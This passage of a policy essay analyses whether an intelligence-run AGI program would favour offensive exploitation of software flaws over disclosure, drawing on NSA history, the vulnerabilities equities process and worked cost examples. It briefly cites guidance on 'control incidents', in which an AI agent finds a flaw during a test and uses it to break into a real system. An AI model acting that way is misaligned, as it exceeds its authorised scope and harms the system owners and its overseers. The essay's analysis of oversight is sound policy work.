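Later research supports the claim that conflicting goals hurt performance. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that US agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they had to take conflicting stances toward the same people or organizations. The NSA does this with Microsoft, whose products it both protects and breaks into. But according to the same study, separating the missions inside an agency can lead to neglected goals or poor coordination. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a mathematical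 model to show that one agency with competing missions can do better than two separate agencies if the tasks need coordination. This is close to the British argument for keeping the NCSC inside GCHQ.

### Do agencies keep flaws because elected leaders want them to?

A simpler explanation is that agencies are following orders. Presidents want intelligence, Congress pays for it, and an agency that keeps a flaw secret to gather intelligence is doing its job. Wilson's work supports this explanation as much as it supports a bias inside the agency. According to an essay in Law & Liberty, he thought officials respond to outside demands as well as to goals with visible results. Biber concedes that congressional committees and President Reagan pushed the Forest Service to cut more timber in the 1980s, so its staff were not acting only on their own preferences.

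There is good evidence that leaders wanted agencies to keep some flaws. Obama's policy was looser than the one his Review Group had proposed, and the 2017 charter exempts flaws bought under nondisclosure agreements. According to an argument described in Fortune, strong encryption adds to the pressure to keep flaws by making spies and police more dependent on them. Zero Day predicted that the number of retained flaws would rise under President Trump, whose administration had promised more hacking. Such a rise would probably be the result of White House policy.

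But orders alone do not seem to explain agencies' choices, since agencies have not always obeyed orders to disclose flaws or submit them for review. From 2010 the rules required the NSA to bring new flaws to an interagency board, and for about three years it mostly did not. Healey's judgment about the firewall flaws supports the same conclusion. The Cipher Brief explains that the review exists to make agencies consider costs and benefits for the whole government and not just for themselves, which would be less necessary if they already did so.

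The change in 2014 offers a rough test, because the NSA had both missions before and after, and Obama was president throughout. Once the White House took over the review, the number of flaws kept each year apparently fell from dozens to fewer than ten. These figures are Healey's estimates and are uncertain, and Obama's wishes had also changed after the Snowden leaks. Still, the drop suggests that leaders can get more disclosure if they run the review themselves, and that issuing a policy was not enough.

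Leaders face the same measurement problem as the agencies. A president can read intelligence reports every morning, but nobody can list the attacks that did not happen because the NSA disclosed a flaw. This imbalance may partly explain a president's preference for keeping flaws. The harm from keeping them was briefly visible after WannaCry, and the White House published its charter six months later.

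## Would an intelligence-run AGI program favor offense?

No government has announced an AGI program in which an intelligence agency controls priorities, access and secrecy. Several people have proposed or predicted a state AGI program in the United States, but none of the public plans appears to put an intelligence agency in sole charge.

### Proposals for a state program

The best-known prediction of a government AGI project is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no startup could handle AI far more capable than people. He imagined the final work happening in a secure government facility. But he did not insist on nationalization, and thought the AI companies might become contractors,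 like Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all else a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to MeriTalk. A forum post, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, quotes a clause asking Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The commission also wanted the defense secretary to give the project priority for supplies. Under this plan, companies would build the AGI, and the Pentagon would mostly fund the work and prioritize it.

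*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) considers how to set up a national project and protect it from spies. It says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies. If that is right, the project would depend heavily on intelligence agencies for protection, even if they didn't run it.

Actual policy is more modest. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced commercial and open-source AI. They may develop their own when a commercial product would not suit their security needs or mission. Under the memorandum, the energy secretary develops national security uses through the Genesis Mission, his department's program for applying AI to science, and the director of national intelligence studies foreign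 AI. The NSA's director helps protect AI companies, plan secure computing facilities and write methods for testing AI. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may contain more.

Some writers doubt that the government will ever go further. In CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as a large customer for a technology it "cannot replicate". *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, another forum post, points out that governments buy steel, computers and jet engines rather than making them, even though armies depend on all three.

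An agency could also gain control gradually, without owning a laboratory. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The NSA's director already decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees control over AI policy moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies, though he attributes the shift more to hurried decisions than to any plan. So far the NSA has some influence over access and secrecy but does not set the AI companies' priorities.

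### The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center

The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center has a defensive job, although its name sounds more like an AGI program than any other NSA body's does. The NSA founded it in September 2023 as the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, the name changed because the government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

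The center was founded to detect and counter vulnerabilities in AI, work with industry and universities, and promote good security practices. The NSA describes it as a key part of its cybersecurity mission. Paul Nakasone, who announced the center, said it would promote the secure use of AI in "our national security systems and our defense industrial base" (SecurityWeek). Like the rest of the NSA's defensive mission, the center leaves protecting hospitals to other departments, though hospitals can use whatever it publishes.

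In October 2026 the center joined CISA, a NIST center and others in publishing ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that its user did not intend (NSA (2026)). For example, an agent might find a flaw during a test and use it to break into a real system. Any company that tests AI agents can follow this advice, so the center's work can benefit people outside its formal remit.

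The center's published remit does not cover what happens when it finds an AI flaw that could help the NSA's spies. If its staff discovered a way to make a popular AI assistant reveal confidential documents, the NSA would face the same choice as with a flaw in Windows, because a foreign ministry and a hospital may both use the assistant.

The center's place in the agency is also uncertain because it is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and Matishak found it unclear what General Rudd's reorganization would do with the Collaboration Center. If the Collaboration Center moved into his new mission center for AI instead of the one for cybersecurity, its defenders might report to a chief who is also responsible for using AI to gather intelligence.

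### The argument from past decisions

The worry that an intelligence-run program would spend too much of its AGI on offense depends on three claims: intelligence agencies have given too little weight to defense, a program run by one of them would inherit its incentives and secrecy, and offense and defense would compete for the same resources. The argument fails if any of these claims is false.

EternalBlue, the firewall flaws and probably Dual_EC_DRBG support the claim that agencies neglected defense in the past, while CurveBall and the British inspectors' reports count against it. The record is worst where nobody outside the agency reviewed its decisions, so it is better evidence about unsupervised agencies than about every program an intelligence agency might run.

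The stakes would also be high enough that a president would follow an AGI program closely, whereas he may never hear of a flaw in a firewall. That would help defense if he cared about defense. If he mainly wanted better intelligence and an advantage over China, his attention would push the program toward offense more than the agency's own habits could.

### What a program would inherit

An agency in charge of the program would choose the program's managers, decide who gets clearances and report to the officials who already read the agency's intelligence. Those officials would ask for more of the same kind of intelligence. They could see the messages the AGI had collected but not the attacks it had prevented, so the program would have the NSA's measurement problem even if most of its staff came from AI companies.

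Putting another agency in charge of an AGI program might do less to limit offense than one would hope. The US Army ran the original Manhattan Project, and in 1947 a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over its work. The commission kept building nuclear weapons because presidents wanted them. An AGI program in the Energy Department could likewise favor offense if the White House asked for it.

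Government AI work can also be secret without an intelligence agency running it. The White House finalized its framework for testing powerful AI models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

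How much an intelligence-run program would favor offense also depends on whether the government builds the model or buys it. A company that sells to the NSA usually wants to sell to banks, hospitals and Microsoft too, so the agency could not easily keep the model to itself. The company might also refuse some uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

The administration is trying to weaken that second check. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system that national security staff depend on. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The policy has a practical reason, since an army cannot plan around a tool it may lose, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during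 an export control dispute (Defense One). But if a supplier cannot withdraw its model, it also cannot stop a use it considers dangerous.

### Can one model serve both missions?

The claim that offense and protection compete is easiest to defend for a single software flaw, since a patch that protects a hospital also keeps a spy from using the flaw. An AI model is different because the same model can help both the hospital and the spy, and neither use makes it less capable.

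That does not end the competition, because the flaws the model finds still lose their value when the software's makers patch them. How much the agency gives up by disclosing them depends on how easily it can find more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its model searches software used by both hospitals and foreign ministries and finds 1,000 flaws at a cost of $20 million. Only 20 are good enough for spying, and each would bring in intelligence worth $6 million a year. The agency would lose nothing by disclosing the other 980, which would give it a disclosure rate of 98 percent, so any dispute would be about the 20.

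If the software contains many more flaws of this quality, the agency can disclose all 1,000 and search again for another $20 million. If finding new flaws and writing exploits for them takes a month, the agency also loses a month's intelligence, worth $10 million, so disclosure costs it $30 million in all.

This assumes that the agency may keep the 20 replacements for a while. If it had to disclose every flaw immediately, it could never use them to collect intelligence, however easy they were to find. When flaws are easy to find, the agency therefore has a reason to use them briefly and then disclose them, but not to give them all up immediately.

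Now suppose the 1,000 flaws are the only ones and nobody else has the model. If the agency discloses them, it loses intelligence worth $120 million a year, or $360 million over three years.

If defenders run the same model, they will find most of the flaws themselves. Say that they patch 80 percent of the remaining flaws each year, at an even pace. Of the 20 useful flaws, 16 then last half a year on average and 4 last the whole first year, so an agency that keeps them all collects

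16 × $3 million + 4 × $6 million = $72 million

Each later year brings in a fifth as much as the year before, so disclosing the flaws at the start would cost the agency only about $89 million over three years.

| Situation | What disclosure costs the agency over three years | What disclosure does for the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws are cheap to find | $30 million | Little, if attackers have a similar model and can find other flaws |
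| The flaws are finite and only the agency has the model | $360 million | Closes the 20 flaws, with no others for attackers to find |
| The flaws are finite and defenders run the same model | $89 million | Closes the 20 flaws about nine months sooner on average |

An official who says that AI will make disclosure painless may be right about the first row of the table, where the agency loses least by disclosing and the hospitals also benefit least. In the second row, the public gains much more from disclosure, but the agency also loses more.

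Once defenders get the model, the agency's 20 flaws lose $271 million of their value to it over three years, even if it discloses none of them. Disclosing them after that would cost it only another $89 million. An agency that cared mainly about offense would therefore have more reason to resist giving defenders the model than to resist disclosing flaws.

Different products will fit different rows. The number of possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software was still rising in November, so flaws there will not run out soon. A phone whose maker constantly searches its own code is closer to the last row. In this example, the public is worst off when the flaws are finite and a state program holds a model that nobody else can match.

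### Computing time, staff and access

Finding a flaw can serve both attack and defense, but the work that follows usually serves only one. A run that turns the flaw into a tool for spying on a ministry does not protect a hospital. That takes other runs to write a patch and check that it does not break anything, and then people to install it. Open-source maintainers already patch far fewer flaws than Anthropic reports to them, so defenders most need help after a flaw has been found.

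Offense and protection would compete for computing time even if the agency reported every flaw to the product's maker. The White House memorandum orders officials to plan how all parts of the "national security enterprise" will get enough advanced computing, which suggests that officials expect it to be scarce. The plan covers the military, the intelligence agencies and others with a national security role. A hospital that needs patches for an old scanner would have no obvious claim on that computing time.

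Skilled people are scarce too. The memorandum calls for special hiring powers and a reserve of outside AI experts. An AGI could eventually do much of the skilled work, which would weaken this part of the argument. But people with clearances would still have to check its output and decide how to use it, and each of them can supervise only a limited number of projects at once.

In April 2026, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but CISA, which defends civilian government networks, did not (Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026)). This is weak evidence about the NSA's motives, since the White House was still negotiating access and the NSA may have had no part in leaving CISA out. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing were also using the model for defense. Still, the example shows that a government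 can equip its spies before its main civilian defender even if nobody has decided that offense matters more.

The executive order could make such gaps regular by giving the government its head start of up to 30 days on new models. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their products. The change also benefits defenders, though that was not his aim.

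Maintainers have been patching about three of Anthropic's reported flaws a day. At that pace, a 30-day delay would mean roughly 90 fewer patches by any given date, and a 90-day delay roughly 270 fewer. These estimates are too high if maintainers have a backlog to work on during the delay, as they do now. The loss would be larger if the new model could write the patches itself.

A program can also choose whether to publish its findings. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing its findings about powerful AI models. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish where possible (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). He pointed out that it had revealed serious security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. An agency that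 wanted to exploit those vulnerabilities would have had a reason to keep them secret.

There are also good reasons to withhold some findings, since a detailed account of how to make a model write exploits would immediately help criminals. And officials have not stopped publishing altogether. The October guidance on control incidents came partly from a NIST center that appears to be the same testing center under a new name. But publishing advice does little to hinder the NSA's spying. A better test would be whether officials publish a finding that helps defenders but exposes one of the agency's own methods.

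### Protecting the program and protecting everyone else

A state that built AGI would need strong defenses. An NSA study named the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem before the agency founded its AI center (SecurityWeek). The program's data centers would run operating systems, network equipment and chips that many other organizations use. If a rival could steal the model through a flaw in one of these products, the program would have a strong reason to get the flaw fixed.

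This reply is right about the motive, but an AGI that could rewrite software reliably might let the program fix the flaw on its own machines and leave it open everywhere else. For most of the internet's history, an agency that wanted a safe copy of Windows had to let Microsoft fix everyone's. If the agency could make private repairs, its self-interest would protect hospitals less than it does now. Its safety would still be partly tied to everyone else's, because updates from the maker would complicate those repairs and some chips would be impossible to alter.

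Fear of sabotage could also strengthen the case for offense. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against an American AGI Manhattan Project because rivals would try to stop it. They expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centers. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

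A threat of cyber sabotage is credible only if a state can get into the other side's AI facilities. Agencies would therefore want to keep flaws in data center software secret, and American companies run much of the same software as Chinese ones. A strategy meant to keep the peace could create a permanent demand for undisclosed flaws. Bombing would not require such flaws, but few governments would want it to be their only option.

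### Would private companies do better?

An intelligence-run AGI program should be compared with the companies that now build the most powerful AI. They also serve customers that conduct offensive operations, so keeping AGI in private hands would not keep it out of espionage. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos, and in August the New York Times reported that the agency was testing the model's ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks (Defense One).

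Private companies have a commercial reason to serve defenders too, because banks, hospitals and software makers pay for protection and far outnumber spy agencies. An intelligence-run program would have no such customers unless the government told it to serve them. But a company that sells widely may sell to criminals by mistake, and a state program could screen its users more strictly.

Competition between companies also gives defenders some protection. If one company gave the NSA a model but refused it to CISA, a competitor could offer CISA something similar. Defenders would have no other supplier if a single program held the only model of its kind.

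### Would central control slow the spread?

Supporters of a single program can argue that secrecy protects everybody. If only one well-guarded organization had the most capable model, criminals and hostile states could not use it to find flaws, so the rediscovery rate and the harm from attacks would be lower.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the wider form of this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found it unclear whether merging the Western projects would improve security. A single project would be easier to guard and would get more government help, but it would also be a more valuable target and might provoke more determined attacks. They thought the effect on the race with China was unclear too. They tentatively opposed a merger because it would concentrate power in very few hands and leave fewer competitors able to check the people in charge.

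Their concern applies more strongly to a program that an intelligence agency ran in secret, because outsiders would know less about what it was doing. A single theft would also do more damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that, under the present arrangement, federal systems full of sensitive model details could attract attackers. The Shadow Brokers leak showed what can happen when one organization stores many exploits together.

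Slowing the spread of AGI helps the public only if somebody uses the extra time to fix security flaws. If rivals would catch up within a year, a program that gave its model to defenders in the first month would leave them eleven months to patch before attackers had anything as good, compared with three months if it waited until the ninth. Central control is compatible with helping defenders early, but an agency that valued the flaws it kept secret would have a reason to wait.

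In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against racing to build AGI at all. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a rival that saw itself losing might go to war before the leader finished. They add that rushing would make the winner more likely to lose control of the AI, and a small domestic group more likely to use it to take power.

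They believe that the United States and China face a problem of trust, in which each would prefer that neither raced and would race only because it feared that the other would. That is more hopeful than the game that Moore and colleagues described for software flaws, in which a country does better by keeping its flaws secret when its rival discloses everything. The games differ because a secret flaw rarely endangers an agency that uses it carefully, whereas an uncontrollable AI would endanger its owner too. If leaders think they can control the AI, the situation becomes more like Moore's game, and each side has a reason to continue even when the other stops.

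### Giving defenders earlier access

The most direct remedy is to let defenders use a new model before attackers can. Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, call this "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). They suggest that, depending on how dangerous a capability is, a developer can promote it widely, manage who may use it, or deny access by default. Even under the most restrictive approach, they want developers to consider giving access to a few trusted defenders.

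Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed much the same idea, and the executive order allows the same approach through its trusted partners. But the government's choices have been hard to follow. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the partner program as one of the most sought-after privileges in American business, despite wide confusion about how it works. A rural hospital is unlikely to get a place ahead of a large bank unless somebody reserves one for it.

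Giving defenders early access to a model also has limits as a protection. As more defenders get access, it becomes more likely that one of them will leak or misuse the model, and many lack the staff to act on what it finds. The program would help those defenders more by sending them finished patches, or by fixing the products they depend on, than by giving them access.

### An equities process for AI capabilities

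The VEP handles flaws one at a time, but an AGI program would need a process that also covered the model that finds them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use powerful models are quietly moving out of open political debate. A formal process would at least make clear who was deciding, but it could repeat several of the VEP's known weaknesses.

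| What the process would have to decide | How the VEP handles the nearest question | Weakness it could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Which models and findings agencies must submit | Covers flaws that are new to the government and not public | Exempts flaws under nondisclosure agreements or shared by allies |
| Who votes | Ten bodies have permanent seats | Hospitals and software users have no seat |
| When defenders get access | Agencies disclose within seven business days of a decision | A dispute can take two months before that |
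| When to reconsider keeping something secret | Every year | Rivals may have caught up by then |
| What the public learns | The law requires a yearly count of disclosures | Only one count has appeared, with no figure for retained flaws |

The rule about what to submit would be the hardest to write because a model's ability to find flaws improves by degrees, whereas a flaw is a definite thing. The executive order deals with this by having the NSA's director set a threshold using a classified test. Breaking Defense reported that Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that developers can't see or contest this test. The same objection would apply to a new process if the agency that wanted to use a model also decided whether the model was powerful enough to require review.

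Nondisclosure agreements could leave the board with little to review. Nearly everything the government learns from a private AI company comes with a promise of confidentiality. If that promise were enough to avoid review, as it is for flaws that agencies buy, the board might see only flaws found by models the government had built itself. The exemption could instead protect the company's trade secrets but still let the board decide what happens to the flaws the company's model found.

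For a powerful model, a more suitable default than full disclosure would be to give vetted defenders prompt access through computers that the developer controls. Publishing the model so that anyone can download it helps attackers as well as defenders, and nobody can take it back. Access is easier to reverse than the disclosure of a flaw, because the developer can close an account that somebody misuses, although defenders would still know what they had already found. An agency would therefore have a weaker excuse for delaying access than it has for delaying the disclosure of a flaw.

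Suppose a state program completes a model that can break into hospital networks and also repair them. The board could give software makers access within two weeks and forbid the agency to use new flaws the model finds for spying until then. It could let the agency apply for exceptions, for example to stop an attack already under way. It could also reserve part of the program's computing time for writing patches, because otherwise the agency could share every flaw it found and still leave overworked volunteers to fix them.

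The board would also have to judge the combined effect of its decisions. Britain's inspectors had doubts about GCHQ on this point. Delaying access once by a month may be reasonable, but if a program released a new model every three months and delayed each by a month, defenders would be a model behind a third of the time.

Nobody could check any of this if the process were as secret as the current framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls that framework "voluntary" in name only, and Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) criticizes the order's lack of openness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for evidence that people can verify, so that they don't have to rely on faith in institutions.

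An AGI program might be easier to inspect than the VEP in one respect, because a data center can record how much computing time each job used, while the attacks that a disclosure prevented are very hard to count. Without revealing any target, a cleared inspector could publish the share of computing time spent protecting civilian systems and how long defenders waited to use a model after the agency first used it. The agency could still label a search for exploits as defensive, so the inspector would need to examine a sample of the jobs and see where their results went.
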